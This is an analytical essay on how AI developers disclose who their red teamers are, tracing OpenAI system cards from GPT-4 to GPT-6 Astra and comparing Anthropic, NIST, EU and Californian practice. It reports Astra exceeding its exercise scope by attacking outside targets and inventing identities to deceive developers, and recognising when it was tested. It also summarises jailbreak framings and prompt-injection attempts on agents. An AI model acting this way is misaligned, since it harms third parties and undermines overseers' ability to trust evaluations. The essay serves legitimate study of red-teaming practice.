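### What 29 countries and 45 languages leave open

Suppose OpenAI's panel had exactly 100 testers from 29 countries, with each tester counted towards one country. If 28 countries supplied one tester each, the other 72 could all come from the United States. In general, when *N* testers come from *k* countries, one country can supply up to *N* − *k* + 1 of them.

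At the other extreme, OpenAI's sentence would also be true if each country had sent three or four people. Two testers picked at random would share a country 52% of the time in the lopsided panel and less than 3% of the time in the even one.

Seventy-two is the upper limit for the largest country if OpenAI counted one country per tester, and nothing in the card indicates that the real figure was that high. But OpenAI may have counted two countries for someone like Roya Pakzad, the GPT-4 tester whom Murgia linked to both the United States and Iran, in which case the largest country's share could be higher.

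The number of countries also does not measure how different they are. The 27 members of the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States add up to 29. A panel from those countries would be unlikely to speak 45 languages, since the Union has only 24 official ones, but it could, because many Europeans and Americans speak another language at home.

A company can reach a high number of languages with very few people. If all 100 testers spoke English and eleven of them each spoke four other languages, with no overlap, the total would be 45 even if the remaining 89 spoke only English. The total also doesn't show which languages the testers used with the model.

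The phrase "geographic backgrounds" makes it difficult to compare GPT-4o's red team with GPT-4's. A Kenyan chemist in Boston would have been part of the skew that OpenAI admitted in 2023, but could have added Kenya to the list of backgrounds in 2024. OpenAI could truthfully have written both descriptions about the same group, so the new wording is weak evidence that the group had changed.

### The case for counting

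A count is easier to check than the word "typically". An auditor with the list of testers could establish whether they represented 29 countries, but could hardly prove that "typically" was wrong. Outsiders can do part of this work because OpenAI published 97 names, though the list may be incomplete. Sherwood News reports that OpenAI paid the testing firm Haize Labs to help red team GPT-4o, but OpenAI thanks only three organisations: METR, Apollo Research and Virtue AI. Haize Labs may have started later, since outside testing of the version for software developers was still going on when the system card came out.

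The count also means that, if each tester represented one country, at least 28 came from outside the country with the most testers. That is about half the number on the GPT-4 panel, where perhaps only a handful had no ties to the West. So the worst case for GPT-4o is better than for GPT-4.

Other signs suggest the change was real. OpenAI had advertised for people from more places, and about 85 of the 97 names in the GPT-4o card don't appear in the cards for GPT-4V or DALL·E 3. Ahmad and colleagues add that the range of voices and accents in the red teamers' recordings helped OpenAI build its tests of how GPT-4o treats different speakers.

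The GPT-4o panel was very probably more varied than its predecessor, but it is unclear by how much, or whether the newcomers spent their time on politics and values, where backgrounds matter most. Unlike in 2023, OpenAI did not explain how the testers' backgrounds might have affected the results, and most readers will find "29 different countries" reassuring. OpenAI could have published the numbers together with a sentence about who was still missing.

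### Sora: nine countries for testers, sixty for artists

OpenAI published the *Sora System Card*, which covers its video generator, on 9 December 2024. External red teamers "located in nine different countries" examined more than 15,000 of the generator's outputs between September and December. OpenAI does not give the number of testers or mention their languages.

"Located in" is clearer and stricter than "geographic backgrounds", since the Kenyan chemist in Boston would count only for the United States. Because the two phrases measure different things, the counts don't show that the range of countries fell from 29 to nine. If OpenAI had counted the GPT-4o testers by location, the number might have been well below 29.

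OpenAI thanks 20 individual red teamers for testing Sora, and all 20 also appear in the GPT-4o card. Their experience was useful because getting a prohibited video out of Sora took skill. For example, they found that a medical or science-fiction setting made it easier to obtain sexual content, and they learned to turn a borderline video into a prohibited one step by step. But a panel of returning testers is hard to reconcile with the network's promise to emphasise new perspectives. OpenAI also thanks Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, which may have brought in others.

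OpenAI found a much wider group to give opinions on Sora as a creative tool. More than 300 artists and other early users, from over 60 countries, made more than 500,000 requests to it over nine months. The company could evidently recruit widely, but artists had an obvious reason to say yes, while red teamers have to spend their days trying to produce violent and sexual videos.

The artists were not a substitute for a broader red team. Their feedback persuaded OpenAI to let paying users download videos without a visible watermark, and to consider allowing more freedom around some sensitive subjects. An artist who receives a clip with an offensive detail will probably delete it and try again. OpenAI did use some of their experience in its safety work, drawing on early users' requests, red teamers' examples and prompts written by GPT-4 to build its internal tests.

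Those tests covered nudity, self-harm, violence and deceptive election content. The election filter caught 98% of the prohibited examples in a set of about 500, which OpenAI based on synthetic prompts. OpenAI doesn't say which countries' elections the examples concerned. A filter could catch most fake footage of American ballot boxes and still miss a video based on a rumour known only to voters in one Indian state.

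### The white paper of November 2024

Eighteen days before the Sora card, Ahmad and colleagues published OpenAI's white paper on external red teaming. They write that the best mix of testers depends on the model and may vary by profession, education level, gender, age, geographic location and languages spoken, a list that includes the characteristics behind the GPT-4 admission. The paper also credits outside testers with knowledge of regional politics and cultural contexts that a company may lack, which suggests that OpenAI still understood that testers' backgrounds matter.

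Yet Ahmad and colleagues do not include skewed composition among the six limitations of red teaming they list. They warn that findings go out of date as models change, and that the work is expensive, can harm the people who do it, and can reveal dangerous techniques. They also mention that testers gain an unfair advantage from seeing a model early, and that people need increasing knowledge to judge a capable model's answers. The shorter account in OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) keeps only three of these limitations and also omits skew.

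A reasonable defence of leaving out skew is that red teaming does not have to be skewed, so the paper may treat composition as a choice to make well in each project and not as a limitation of the method. But a company can also reduce harm to testers, with fair pay and mental health support, and the paper lists that harm as a limitation. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 also suggests that skew is a predictable result of choosing people for their expertise.

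Several of the listed limitations would tend to narrow panels. If testers need ever more knowledge to judge a model's answers, a company will look for people with more degrees. High costs discourage it from adding another ten languages. Ahmad and colleagues are especially concerned about psychological harm to members of marginalised groups, who are often the people a panel lacks. Their concern is a good reason to recruit these testers carefully, but a cautious company might not recruit them at all.

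Ahmad and colleagues hope that automated methods will ease some of these problems. In the method that OpenAI announced alongside the white paper, a language model proposes harmful requests, such as how to steal a car or build a bomb, and a second model learns to trick ChatGPT into answering them. The second model is rewarded for attacks that differ from its earlier ones. This makes the attacks more varied, but they still cover only the harms that the first model proposes.

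An appendix to the white paper lists sixteen example areas of testing, with questions for each, but none is devoted to languages or regions. The bias questions cover race, ethnicity and religion, and the politics questions cover campaign materials and voter targeting, so a tester could pursue either topic in any country. The white paper describes the questions as illustrative and says red teamers are expected to help shape them. Still, a company that recruits by subject and starts from this list would have to consider languages separately.

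For some models, a skew towards Western, English-speaking and academic testers would be a minor fault. OpenAI says that outside testers of its o1 models, released in 2024, worked on attempts to get round safeguards, planning of real-world attacks, the natural sciences and AI research. For much of that work, scientific skill matters more than nationality. It was a less suitable basis for choosing testers of general-purpose products that people use to discuss religion and elections.

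Ahmad and colleagues write that developers "might choose to disclose" details such as their testers' backgrounds and focus areas, but they do not recommend a minimum level of disclosure. In the Sora card, OpenAI disclosed how many countries the testers were in but did not name the countries or describe the testers' backgrounds.

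## Whether later system cards say who the testers were

Neither OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) nor its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states how many red teamers took part, which countries they came from or which languages they spoke. OpenAI released Sora 2, a new version of its video generator, ten months after its white paper left it to developers whether to describe their testers. It released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, in September 2026 and called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

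| Question | Sora 2 (September 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who employed the testers? | OpenAI; outside testers came from its "Red Team Network" | OpenAI, five named organisations and four unnamed ones |
| How many red teamers? | Not stated | Not stated |
| How long did they work? | Not stated | Three days for one organisation, otherwise not stated |
| What were their fields? | Not stated | "Highly technical" for one group; otherwise only the organisations' specialities |
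| Which countries? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Which languages? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Which demographic traits? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Were individual testers thanked by name? | No | No |
| Did OpenAI say the testers' make-up may have biased the results? | No | No |

OpenAI gave no figures for GPT-4V or DALL·E 3, some for GPT-4o and the first Sora, and none for the two models discussed here. It published other cards in between, so the table can't show when the company stopped giving figures. The table also doesn't indicate what other developers disclose.

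### Sora 2: a network without numbers

In the introduction to the Sora 2 card, OpenAI mentions only "internal red teamers", who helped it identify new problems such as videos that use a person's likeness without consent. The summary on OpenAI's website has the same wording. Three pages after the introduction, OpenAI adds that it also worked with external testers from its Red Team Network, evidently the pool of outside experts it advertised in 2023. Someone who read only the introduction would conclude that nobody outside the company had tested the model.

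The reference to the network is slightly informative, because OpenAI had wanted members from many places who spoke more than one language. Some of the Sora 2 testers may well have fitted that description, but OpenAI picks a different group for each project. For the first Sora, it at least gave a number of countries and thanked testers by name. In the Sora 2 card, it thanks its own communications, brand design, legal and product policy teams, among others, but no outside testers.

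OpenAI says more about what the testers did. They tried to produce sexual content, extremism, self-harm, violence and political persuasion, and tested the rules about young people and the use of real people's faces. They uploaded forbidden material and looked for ways around the safeguards. OpenAI used their findings to adjust its filters and lists of blocked words. Such lists depend on who contributes to them, because a word that no tester knows will not be included.

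The testers' ideas also shaped the card's scores. OpenAI collected thousands of hostile prompts through red teaming and ran them through a version of Sora 2 that does not refuse requests. It graded the resulting videos and used them in automated tests of its filters. The filters blocked 96.82% of the unsafe videos for extremism and hate, and 95.52% of those for forbidden political persuasion.

These percentages measure how well the filters performed on harms that the red teamers thought of. Suppose the set contained 1,000 extremist videos and the filters caught 968. If testers from other countries had added 50 videos based on local insults, and the filters had missed them all, the score would have dropped from 96.8% to 92.2% even though the filters hadn't changed.

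A grader who didn't recognise the insults would cause a different error. OpenAI also measured how often the filters let harmless videos through, and the figure for extremism and hate was 99.11%. The grader might label a video of cheerful lamplighters beside a burning granary as harmless, and letting it through would then count as a correct result.

OpenAI had ways to learn about harms that its testers had missed. It first released Sora 2 by invitation, and viewers could report videos in the app. A member of the insulted minority could have reported the lamplighter video, but only after someone had made and shared it. OpenAI says Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026.

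### Organisations in place of individual experts

OpenAI itself recruited individual experts to test GPT-4 and named most of them, but in the GPT-6 Astra card it names organisations. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined whether the model would break the rules of a cybersecurity exercise and how well it could control its visible reasoning. Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage. SecureBio, a nonprofit, assessed the model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and the security lab Irregular measured how well the model could attack software. Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in material Astra reads could take control of it.

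Four "private red-teaming organizations" also tried to get around the model's safeguards. OpenAI doesn't name them, and some may be among the five it names elsewhere.

Models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks is probably one reason for the change. According to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, OpenAI said it planned to hire red teaming organisations as part of its response to this risk. GPT-5 had scored 27% on a hacking test, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% a few months later. A company testing whether a model can break into a well-defended browser will have more use for a team of security specialists with their own equipment than for a sociologist who can contribute 10 hours.

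Organisations can also build tests that most individuals could not. UK AISI simulated a cybersecurity exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models produced the replies from websites and software projects, so Astra could do no real damage. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. In some cases it invented identities to deceive the developers of a software project. Attacks outside the exercise fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

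SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a finding that led directly to a fix. The organisation received Astra's successor on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its release. One of SecureBio's tests asks for help evading the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material. An early variant with its separate biological filters switched off rarely refused, while the variants with full safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

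Neither finding depended much on the testers' nationality. Both required technical skill, early access and a developer willing to act on the result. The change from individual testers to organisations has probably improved testing on these subjects.

It has also made the testers harder to identify. Murgia could find and interview GPT-4's testers, and outsiders know from her article that only one of them was African. A journalist who wanted to do the same for GPT-6 Astra would have to identify the four unnamed organisations and ask each of the named ones which employees and contractors had worked on the model.

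An organisation's name is a poor guide to its staff's backgrounds. A Kenyan chemist in Boston could work for SecureBio, and neither her country nor her languages would appear in OpenAI's card. UK AISI is part of the British government but could employ people who grew up in many countries.

OpenAI's description of the four organisations therefore leaves it unclear whether the testers have become more or less varied. The description would fit a company with freelancers in twenty countries, which could easily be more diverse than a panel OpenAI put together itself. It would also fit a company of ten people who studied computer security at the same two universities, which would be less diverse than OpenAI's panel.

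The change also adds a second round of selection, because OpenAI chose the experts for GPT-4 itself, but for GPT-6 Astra it chose organisations, which then chose the people. OpenAI might not know the testers' countries or languages unless it had asked. Boru Gollo, the Nairobi lawyer who noticed GPT-4's prejudices, could have tested GPT-6 Astra only if one of these organisations had wanted a Kenyan lawyer.

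### Familiar testers and a clean result

OpenAI writes that its work with the four organisations builds on "longstanding relationships". Testers who return for several models get to know the company's policies and safeguards and can refine their methods of attack. OpenAI's 2023 promise to emphasise new perspectives is a reason to recruit new testers instead. Experience probably matters more than new perspectives when the task is to defeat a filter, but testers who return for every model have the same gaps in their knowledge each time.

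The four organisations had more access than ordinary users. They used a testing interface that showed the stage at which a safeguard had blocked a request, so they could concentrate on the weak points. They combined manual and automated methods and sent records of their attacks to OpenAI.

They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. OpenAI judged how serious a jailbreak was by first checking how much forbidden help it unlocked, and then whether the model still worked well while jailbroken. For cybersecurity, it used a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code.

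This standard makes a narrow group of testers less likely to overlook a successful attack, because a program that breaks into a browser works regardless of who examines it. The group could still fail to think of the attack. How reassuring the result is therefore depends on how many people tried, for how long and with what range of ideas, and OpenAI doesn't report any of this.

The card gives some of this information for Apollo Research, which tested Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on two of them. That reasoning often included remarks that Astra was probably being tested, and Apollo concluded that, with so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. UK AISI similarly warned that it had tested only a small range of undesired behaviours. The four unnamed organisations may have had similar reservations, but the card does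 not include any from them.

### The people who attacked dots

The GPT-6 Astra card describes individual red teamers in only one place, an appendix that OpenAI added on 29 September 2026. The appendix covers dots, agents that run continuously on Astra. A dot has its own browser and can handle a user's email, calendar and shopping without waiting for instructions. The testers came from teams inside and outside the company, and OpenAI calls them "highly technical red-teamers deeply familiar with our models and systems".

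In 2023, OpenAI also described its testers' expertise, but said that choosing them for it had introduced biases. In the new appendix, it presents technical skill and familiarity with its products only as strengths, though these testers are probably at least as specialised as the GPT-4 panel.

Their task was less purely technical than the description suggests, because many of the attacks were forms of fraud. Testers pretended to be colleagues, online marketplaces or other automated agents, and tried to make a dot reveal private data or go beyond its instructions. In one example, they tried to get data sent from an openai.com address to a gmail.com address. All such attempts failed. The example suggests that at least some of the testing was done in an imitation of OpenAI's office.

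Fraud varies by place because it copies what people there are used to. The market trader who knows about mobile payment scams might have posed as a customer claiming to have sent too much money by mistake and urgently needing the difference back, when no payment was ever made. Someone who has spent ten years in computer security in California may know many ways to hide an instruction in an attachment but may never have come across this trick.

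OpenAI also tested dots with an automated attacker. It sent them 50,000 simulated emails, including 16,600 attacks, none of which succeeded. In a second test, the attacker repeatedly rewrote one email in response to the dot's behaviour and failed in all 2,638 attempts. The human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for permission. OpenAI changed its instructions to the agents and reported that this fixed the problems in the situations it retested.

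The comparison may be unfair to the automated attacker, which may have been run against a later version with better instructions. Still, the human testers found problems worth fixing, so their work was not redundant even though thousands of automated attacks failed.

### Where automated tests get their ideas

For one part of its automated search for jailbreaks, OpenAI estimates that the tested model used 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. The company warns that this covers only part of the effort, since it leaves out the models that wrote the attacks. OpenAI gives no corresponding figure for the hours people spent.

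Models such as GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained to attack other models, wrote the prompts for one set of tests covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology attacks, compared with 5.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gap exists because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. This was sensible, because a model can learn to resist one attacker's style without becoming safer in general. But the second attacker worked on the same three subjects, so although the test shows that Astra's defences extend to new methods of attack, it can't show whether they extend to harms outside those subjects.

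OpenAI took other tests from real conversations. Its main set of safety tests resembles difficult ones, particularly those where earlier models had not responded ideally. This is a serious argument against worrying too much about who the red teamers are, because ChatGPT's users are far more varied than any panel and bring up subjects no panel would think of. A user in the lamplighters' country, for example, might well ask for a song about the capital.

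Real conversations can supply the right questions, but someone at OpenAI, or a model acting for it, would still have to notice bad answers. For factual errors, the company lets users do this. It tests Astra on conversations in which people flagged a mistake, so a Peruvian who knows that an answer about Peruvian law is wrong can contribute to the test. The card doesn't describe a similar process for hateful or insulting answers.

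Some of the new tests make the user's intent especially hard to recognize. OpenAI had Astra respond to conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals it, so the model has to pick up hints. People hint at such things differently depending on their language, age and religion, and a reader in Chicago may miss a phrase that would alarm one in Manila. The card reports large improvements on these tests but doesn't mention which languages the conversations were in or who judged the hints.

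The tests for users under 18 raise a similar question, because one category covers age-restricted goods and age limits differ between countries. A 16-year-old can legally buy beer in Germany but not in the United States. OpenAI may have good reasons to apply one strict rule everywhere, but readers can't tell whether anyone from outside the United States helped write it.

OpenAI comes closest to admitting skew in the card when it discusses its employees. To predict how Astra would behave as a programming assistant, the company reran 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the result is mainly informative about risks inside the company, because employees use the model differently from customers.

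The warning is about the kind of work people do, not their nationality or education, but the reasoning is the same as in the GPT-4 admission. If a narrow group supplies the material for a test, the result may not hold for everyone else. OpenAI applied this reasoning to the employees whose tasks it reused, but not to the people it asked to attack the model.

### What fills the card instead

According to its contents list, OpenAI's original GPT-6 Astra card has about six pages on "Model Safety", which covers images, the protection of teenagers and answers to harmful requests. It has about 23 pages on alignment and 27 or 28 on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. The assessment of biological, cyber and self-improvement risks starts on page 71.

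No section covers bias, politics or languages, though the automated tests include hate and extremism as categories. By contrast, OpenAI discussed the model's politics and values in the GPT-4 card.

The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, puts the assessment of catastrophic risks much nearer the beginning, directly after the sections on training and on the company's internal use of the model.

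There is a good case for these priorities. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A mistake in cybersecurity could do far more damage than an offensive song, and the testers' nationality matters less for cybersecurity testing.

But Astra is also a product for the general public, who will ask it about elections, marriage and their neighbours' religion, as they asked GPT-4. Those conversations now make up a smaller share of the card, and a reader can't tell whether the same is true of the testing.

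### The experts whose numbers OpenAI gives

Elsewhere in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI compares the model's scores with those of human experts to decide whether the model's knowledge of biology is dangerous. There it does report how many experts there were and what qualified them.

One test consists of 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories. According to OpenAI, SecureBio recruited 36 virologists, who answered 22.1% correctly on average. OpenAI set its warning level at 31%, roughly the score that one expert in five would beat, and Astra scored 55.78%. The comparison group for a test on published laboratory procedures was 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Astra scored 41.36% on that test, below the warning level of 54%. OpenAI used 12 scientists with doctorates for a third test, on unpublished procedures.

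Readers need these details because the warning level depends on who took the test. It would have been lower with first-year students and higher with leading professors. With only 12 people, two or three strong test-takers could raise it noticeably.

Just as the warning level depends on the experts' abilities, the meaning of a red team's failure to find anything depends on the testers' abilities. Reporting that 12 people with doctorates in virology found no way past the biological safeguards would be more useful than reporting that four organisations found none. Adding that three of the virologists had also tried in Mandarin or Russian would be more useful still.

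OpenAI also reports that, to help set other limits, it surveyed 14 outside experts about three new tests of biological design and invited 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to a two-day workshop on future risks. It mentions their professions but not their countries, though the omission hardly matters for this work.

In these examples, OpenAI published the size and qualifications of a group without revealing anyone's identity, even when the subject was biological weapons. This weakens one possible excuse for the missing information about red teamers, which is that publishing it would identify them.

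### How to read a card that doesn't describe its testers

The lack of information about the Sora 2 testers isn't evidence that they were mostly Western, English-speaking or academic. OpenAI may have used a more varied group than it did for GPT-4o, or a narrower one, and the system card would look the same either way.

Companies can have legitimate reasons for leaving out details about their testers. People who know how to make a pathogen more dangerous may not want strangers to know that they tested a model for this. Contracts with outside organisations may require staff lists to stay confidential. In a small group, a combination of traits can also identify someone, such as the only Farsi-speaking chemist. These reasons justify withholding names and some combinations of traits, but they do not explain why a card should omit the total number of testers or the languages they used.

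The GPT-4 system card described which way the testers skewed. The GPT-4o card omitted this description, but readers could still roughly estimate how skewed the panel could be from its count of 29 countries. The Sora 2 and GPT-6 Astra cards give no number for calculating even a worst case.

Outsiders also can no longer track changes in who the testers are. They could see which testers had returned by comparing the names in the cards from GPT-4V to the first Sora, but nobody outside OpenAI and its contractors can do the same for Sora 2 and GPT-6 Astra.

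OpenAI is willing to correct a card when readers might draw too strong a conclusion from it. On 9 September 2026, six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, it expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests. It now explains that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A sentence about who had looked for failures, and in which languages, would have helped readers judge which settings those were.

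## What fuller disclosure looks like, and what rules require

About six months before OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card, Anthropic described a group of red teamers in much greater detail, though no law required it to. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) reports how the company found its testers, what it paid them, how unevenly they shared the work and how they compared with the US population.

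### Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers

Anthropic collected the attacks between November 2021 and June 2022 from 324 people, all based in the United States. It recruited 307 of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through Upwork, a freelancing site. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations with a model and could finish at least ten conversations in an hour, so they made at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage. Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour.

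The company also asked the workers to fill in a short survey based on US census categories, and 115 of them did. Ganguli and colleagues tabulate the answers on gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity, education and disability. The respondents were 60 women, 54 men and one non-binary person, and none were under 25. Ninety-four described themselves as white, ten as Black and three as Asian, and 74 had at least a college degree.

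Ganguli and colleagues conclude that the group "may not be fully representative of the U.S. population". They report that 79% of the workers were white, against 75.8% in the census, and that 66% had a college degree, against 32.9%. (The counts in their table give 82% and 64%.) Anthropic had not selected these people for their credentials, yet graduates were about twice as common among them as in the country, so recruiting outside universities doesn't guarantee a less educated panel.

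The table is detailed enough that readers can also find gaps Ganguli and colleagues don't discuss. Only one of the 115 respondents chose "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish", although Hispanic people make up nearly a fifth of the US population. The wording probably explains part of this gap. Each person appears under one heading, while the census records Hispanic origin separately from race, so some Hispanic workers may have chosen "white". Even so, the gap looks much larger than the one for white workers.

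Nearly two thirds of the workers (209 of 324) did not answer the survey, so the share of graduates among all of them could in principle have been anywhere from 23% to 87%. Among those who answered, 64% had degrees. The full group would have matched the national figure only if about 33 of the missing workers, or 16%, had degrees. Some skew towards graduates is therefore very likely.

About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, so the make-up of the whole group may differ greatly from that of these 50. Anthropic collected the survey answers anonymously and could not link them to anyone's attacks, so it can't check for this difference or study whether people of different backgrounds attacked the model differently.

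Raters also disagreed about how successful the attacks were. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with each other and the original attacker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to yes or no. The published success rates therefore depend partly on who did the rating.

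The paper doesn't give the workers' languages, countries of birth or professions, the traits that matter most for testing abroad. It compares the workers with the US population, although people elsewhere might also use the models. Weidinger and colleagues likewise published tables of ethnicity, gender, disability, age and religion for testers who all lived in the United States.

### Six questions about a red team

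Feffer and colleagues examined how much organisers disclosed about six red-teaming exercises: those on Microsoft's Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, plus the public event at DEF CON. They found no standard for what to report. For example, organisers usually published what they paid crowdworkers but not what they paid experts.

They propose a list of questions for future red teams, including six about the testers. The table applies these six to the passage on testers in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the system card, and to Anthropic's paper.

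| Question | OpenAI on GPT-4 | Ganguli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who could join, and why? | People with research or experience in chosen risk areas | US crowdworkers from two platforms; no reason given for limiting it to one country |
| How similar were the testers? | "Typically" Western ties and higher education; no figures | Counts for six traits, from 115 of 324 people |
| How many were insiders and how many outsiders? | More than 50 outsiders; about 60 employees in the acknowledgements | 324 outsiders; staff also tested informally, number not given |
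| How was expertise distributed? | Thirteen fields, without the number of people in each | Unknown, as the paper acknowledges |
| What blind spots might they have? | Politics, values, default behaviour and risks that academics and AI companies overlook | No attacks involving computer code; staff found role-playing attacks that are missing from the data |
| What incentives did they have? | Not stated | Pay rates; paying per task encouraged repetitive attacks |

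OpenAI's disclosure is strongest on blind spots, where it named subjects on which the testers' backgrounds had probably affected the results. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic say less about this, though they suggest that more domain experts might have tried the attacks involving code that their dataset lacked. Their paper is better on almost everything that can be counted. A developer could combine the two approaches in about a page, since Anthropic's demographic table takes up less than that.

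The list is meant for planning, and Feffer and colleagues call it a starting point rather than a finished guideline. They recommend that organisers publish, at a minimum, the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the developer fixed and what other tests it ran. This shorter list omits the testers' backgrounds, so a developer could follow the recommendation in full and still leave readers unable to detect a skew.

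### What people who do the testing say about who takes part

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and attended three public events: the one at DEF CON, an expert test of election misinformation, and a community event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. Their interviewees described three kinds of useful expertise: knowledge of AI, knowledge of a field such as medicine, and knowledge of a culture gained by living in it.

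Interviewees disagreed about whether red teams needed more experts or more ordinary people. One, who worked in industry on the ethics of machine learning, wanted red teams to "go beyond just academics". Another, an academic who audits algorithms, thought that experts like herself were less representative of users than ordinary people. But an adviser on AI governance complained that companies were handing the work to outside firms whose recruits had no relevant training, and asked, "Who are these people?" Better disclosure would help both sides by letting readers judge whether a panel had too many specialists or too few.

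Participants at these events used cultural knowledge to test the models. At DEF CON, a community college student asked a model about her home town in India, which she said was so small that even Google had no information about it. The model gave only a general answer. In Tulsa, a model could not answer a participant's questions about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black community in Georgia whose land now lies under a reservoir. These questions required no technical skill, but few people outside those communities would have thought to ask them.

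Singh and colleagues add that companies have an incentive to seek cultural knowledge from crowdworkers and volunteers, who are cheaper and easier to find than specialists. People with this knowledge may therefore get less time and less influence over the test than chemists and security researchers.

The report can't establish how many red teamers are Western or academic. Singh and colleagues found interviewees through their own contacts and then through referrals from those interviewees, and they say the sample is not statistically representative. Nine of the 26 interviewees worked in industry.

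### What official texts ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues technical guidance on AI. In its generative AI profile of July 2024 (AI 600-1), NIST links the quality of red teaming to the testers' backgrounds and favours demographically diverse teams that know the culture in which people will use the system. But it doesn't ask developers to publish who the testers were, and compliance is voluntary. The wording is tentative too. On reporting AI incidents, for example, NIST writes that organisations "could consider developing guidelines". The profile's references include Feffer and colleagues' paper, so NIST staff had probably seen the questions about testers.

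Feffer and colleagues reviewed the comments NIST received while preparing its guidance. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wanted red teamers who represented a system's expected users. Google asked for flexible rules and thought outside red teaming should be required or recommended only where it was necessary and technologically feasible.

In a pilot evaluation, NIST (2025) had red teamers try to make chatbots reveal television plots, suggest unsuitable food or invent travel information. The questionnaire NIST gave them afterwards, which it published, covers the number of attacks, the effort they took, the tester's strategy and how often it was obvious that the chatbot had broken a rule. It doesn't cover the tester's country, languages or education, though NIST may have recorded these during recruitment. These details could have mattered, because the food task stood in for risks such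 as harmful bias, and NIST based its own fixed questions for that task on hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July.

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document their adversarial testing for regulators, but not for the public. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree, with some exceptions, to use independent outside evaluators and to explain their choice to the EU's AI Office. The evaluators need relevant skills and good security, but developers don't have to report the evaluators' nationalities or languages.

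California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, also binds companies. It requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the extent to which third parties took part. The GPT-6 Astra card, with its five named organisations and four unnamed ones, would probably meet this requirement without any information about the individual testers. The requirement also doesn't cover risks such as ethnic insults or false rumours about a minority, where the testers' backgrounds matter more.

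University researchers run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose. *OpenAI* (2024), the index's scorecard for GPT-4, gave the company no points on disclosure of the employers, locations or wages of the people who produced its data. The definition of wages covers people who create red teaming data "used to control the model", so it apparently excludes testers whose attacks OpenAI used only to assess the model.

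The same scorecard includes a question about the people behind the training data, and lists the share of native English speakers as one figure a company might give. Red teaming reports lack this sort of detail. The index's organisers changed their questions in 2025, so the scores reflect what they looked for in 2024.

| Text | Report who the testers were? | Report whether outsiders took part? | Binding? |
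|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile | No, but recommends diverse teams | No, but recommends independent assessors | No |
| EU code of practice | Only outside evaluators' qualifications, to the AI Office | Yes, to the AI Office | Signing is voluntary; the AI Act is binding |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, in public, for catastrophic risks | Yes |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, May 2024 | Only for people who produce data for the model | Yes | No |

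A developer could therefore satisfy both binding laws without telling the public which countries its testers came from or which languages they used.

### Reasons for withholding details, and partial remedies

Testers' privacy is the strongest reason for caution about disclosure, but developers can let each tester decide how much to reveal. OpenAI thanked 97 GPT-4o testers by name, one with only an initial for a surname. Singh and colleagues gave their interviewees pseudonyms and broad job descriptions, except for a few who asked to be named. Even their careful table of interviewees doesn't include countries or languages.

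Grouped figures protect people who want to stay anonymous. Google published some in *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on one of its early chatbots, for the people who talked to the model and rated its answers. Among 106 volunteers, 86% answered an optional survey. Google had removed identifying details from the records to protect privacy, so it counted anyone who took part twice as two people, which made the figures slightly less accurate. The paper also acknowledges that the crowdworkers "may not be fully reflective of the user base". Users are a better comparison for a chatbot than the national population Anthropic chose, but the paper gives no figures for them.

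Grouping testers by region takes more care when a panel is small. Suppose a developer has 20 testers: 12 from North America, five from Europe, two from South Asia and one from Africa. Leaving out the last number would not hide the African tester, because a reader could subtract the other 19 from the total. The developer would have to combine the two smallest groups and report three people from South Asia or Africa. This protects the tester, but readers can no longer tell whether anyone from Africa took part.

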